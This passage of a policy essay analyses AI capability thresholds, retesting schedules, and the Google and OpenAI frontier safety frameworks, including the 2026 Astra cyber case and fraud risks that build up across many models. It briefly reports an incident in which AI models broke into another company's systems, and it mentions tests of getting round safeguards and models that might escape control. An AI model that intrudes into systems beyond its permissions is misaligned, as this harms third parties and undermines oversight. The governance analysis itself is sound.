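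Some older industries also use more than one level. Koessler and colleagues describe a common arrangement with two limits. Risk must never exceed the upper limit. If it is above the lower one, operators must keep reducing it until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth.

### How often to retest

AI can pass the warning level the day after a test, and nobody will know until the next one, so the evaluator should also subtract the gain expected between tests. In the score example, testing every six months lowers the warning level from 66 to 61, while testing every month lowers it only to about 65.

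A reasonable rule is to test often enough that the expected gain between tests is no larger than the measurement error. With an error of 4 points and a gain of 10 points a year, that means testing about every five months, or every two and a half months if progress doubles to 20 points a year. But more frequent testing can't make up for a slow response. At 20 points a year, even continuous testing would require a warning level of 56.

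Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, follows similar logic. It sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels and allows for more frequent tests or different thresholds if progress makes the safety buffer too small. But the alert is meant to show that a model might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment, so the buffer is based on the time between tests. Hospitals or banks could need much longer to prepare.

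Google may also move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level. Moving the threshold is sensible when the original was a poor guess, but it also gives a company an easy way to avoid acting on an inconvenient warning. Outsiders should therefore be able to see each change and the reason for it.

### How much warning the companies got

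In March 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google as saying that revisions "in the next few months" could reach the critical level. Google sped up its own preparations, but a few months is little time for anyone who has to replace equipment.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 was similar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* reports that the company decided to treat all future models as though they could reach High in hacking, which avoids the risk of a late warning. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On 7 August, it decided that it could not rule out Critical for a model called Astra.

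"Cannot rule out" works as a margin for error. If the threshold is 80 and a model scores 74, but its true figure could be 8 points higher, a company using this rule acts as though the model has passed the threshold. In Astra's case, further testing supported the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. One confirmed case doesn't show how often the rule gives false alarms.

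Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a separate incident in which its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Reaching the highest level therefore led to a delay and stronger protections, not a ban.

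A warning can come early enough for the company that builds the model but too late for others. OpenAI had about six months between its first High model and a possible Critical one, and it prepared Astra's safeguards in about four weeks. The hospitals in the earlier example needed 12 months.

### Numbers and words in company frameworks

The table below compares the OpenAI and Google frameworks on the harms that matter most here. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, but in September it was still applying the Critical level shown in the table.

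| Framework | Hacking | Persuasion and manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High: removes existing obstacles to attacking on a larger scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | Removed in April 2025 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers, the upper two worded much like High and Critical | Included, with no tiers |
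| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | One critical level: "sufficient uplift" to add expected harm "at severe scale" | One exploratory critical level: can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour |

None of these entries contains a number that an outsider could compare with a test result. OpenAI's newer framework does quantify severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Those figures suit a catastrophe better than fraud, because a million scams costing $3,000 each would total $3 billion, yet no single scam would come near the limit.

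Google has a similar gap. In April 2026, it added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, which would naturally include large-scale fraud. So far it has set these levels for biological and similar weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not for hacking or manipulation.

Other companies also mostly defined their thresholds in words rather than numbers when Jackson and colleagues compared their frameworks in January 2026. Amazon's threshold for hacking referred to "material uplift" and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift", although Amazon specified a user with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking. Meta's thresholds came closest to the approach taken here, because they started from outcomes such as large-scale fraud. xAI had no threshold for hacking and relied on its models to refuse harmful requests. METR, an outside organization, has proposed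 tiers with illustrative numbers from common tests.

Google's warning level once included a rough number. Newman and colleagues' account of the Gemini 2.5 Pro results describes help with attacks that could cut costs or resources by "an order of magnitude or more". The current wording has no such figure, which makes it less useful to evaluators, because they can use a tenfold fall in cost directly in a break-even calculation but not "sufficient uplift".

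A good reason to define a warning level in words is that tests become outdated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 recent flaws. A threshold tied to the old test would have become useless. But a company can keep the general wording and publish the current test and passing score beside it. OpenAI already uses performance levels fixed in advance to judge whether a model may have reached a new tier. Publishing them would let outsiders check how much time the warning leaves.

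Vague words can also hide a misplaced threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, points out that the High threshold refers to automating attacks, although AI might help human hackers enormously before it automates anything. This matters a lot for the harms in the earlier sections, because a tool that let one scammer do the work of 50 would be dangerous even if the scammer still had to start each call.

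### Persuasion before and after release

OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion as a risk. In April 2025, OpenAI began handling it instead through its Model Spec (a description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Critics objected. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

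OpenAI returned to the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements. It argues that monitoring after release deals with many manipulation risks better than testing before release. The earlier evidence on exposure partly supports this, because tests before release can't show how many people a campaign will reach. However, monitoring can detect misuse only once it has begun, so it gives no time to prepare. It also covers only OpenAI's own services, so it would miss a campaign that runs an open model elsewhere.

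Google, by contrast, has a way to test for manipulation, the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, but hasn't published the result that would count as reaching its harmful-manipulation level. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the level that September, and the company still called it exploratory in 2026. A single threshold would be hard to defend. Because researchers can't ethically cause serious harm, the experiments measured small changes in belief and behaviour, and somebody has to judge how such changes would add up across a country. EU law has the same difficulty, since its ban on manipulative AI techniques applies only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm".

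For now, an evaluator could combine the two approaches by measuring persuasive effect before release and the number of political conversations afterwards. A large rise in either would be a reason to recheck the other.

### When no single model crosses the line

All of these frameworks test a company's own models, but society may cross a threshold even when no new model does. Suppose a scam becomes profitable once a call costs $3 or less. A company tests its new model, finds that a call costs $6, and releases the model. The following month, a hosting service cuts the price of an older open model, which brings the cost of a call with that model down to $2.80. Under Google's framework, a later version of a model gets a new full assessment if its capabilities or performance have improved enough to undermine the earlier judgment, but another company's price cut would not trigger one.

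Several models used together can also do things that none of them can do alone. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents at exploiting software flaws. A criminal could use one company's model to research victims, another's to write messages and an open model to clone voices, and each model might pass its own test.

The usual ways of assigning responsibility work badly here. Koessler and colleagues discuss the legal "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the model. If ten similar models are available, the harm would probably have happened without any one of them, so by that test none of the ten companies is responsible. Google's framework allows similar reasoning. When Google judges whether a release is acceptable, it can consider whether other public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards,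 in which case one more model adds little risk.

That reasoning is correct for each release, and a company that held back alone might achieve nothing. But if every company reasons this way, total expected losses can keep growing. Twenty releases that each add $1 million in expected losses would all stay under a limit of $2 million per release, but together they would add $20 million. Koessler and colleagues warn of a worse situation, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

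One answer is to limit the total. The American space industry used to have separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), each 30 in a million. It replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A regulator could likewise limit the total yearly losses from a type of scam, whichever models the scammers use.

The warning level then has to apply to the cheapest system available to the public, not the newest model. A public body such as AISI or CAISI could run the same simulated scam call every month on leading closed models, open models and combinations of them, and publish the lowest cost. In the example, this index would have fallen from $6 to $2.80 in one month. A monthly index couldn't have given a year's warning of that fall, but it would have shown at once that the threshold had been crossed. To get earlier warning, the testers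 could calculate what the call would cost on each open model at the lowest price that hosting services charge for models of its size. They should publish the cost without naming the system, so that the index doesn't help criminals choose one.

An index can't include private models or stolen access, so the public body would also need figures on attempted fraud from banks and telephone companies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reviews the framework and criticises its reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help set thresholds and warn when AI approaches them. Such bodies seem necessary as well as desirable for thresholds that no single company can see.

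A warning also has to oblige somebody to act. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require AI developers, model hosts, companies that build products on models, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an interest in sharing these duties, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because a developer can't withdraw a model that others have already copied. The proposal concerns security against hacking. For fraud and deepfakes, governments would also need to give duties to banks, which can delay payments, and to platforms, which can restrict a tool or remove an account.

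Dividing the work among several measures can keep harm under a limit when no single measure would. Suppose scam losses are heading for $50 million a year and the limit is $20 million. Payment delays alone would halve the losses to $25 million, and identity checks by hosting services alone would cut them by 30%, to $35 million. Together, the two would cut losses to $17.5 million if their effects are independent.

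Banks could fairly object that they would be paying for a problem AI companies helped create. A government can give each duty to whoever can carry it out most cheaply and charge part of the cost to the companies that profit from the tools. It would have to settle this before the warning comes, because an argument about who pays could easily use up the year the warning was meant to provide.
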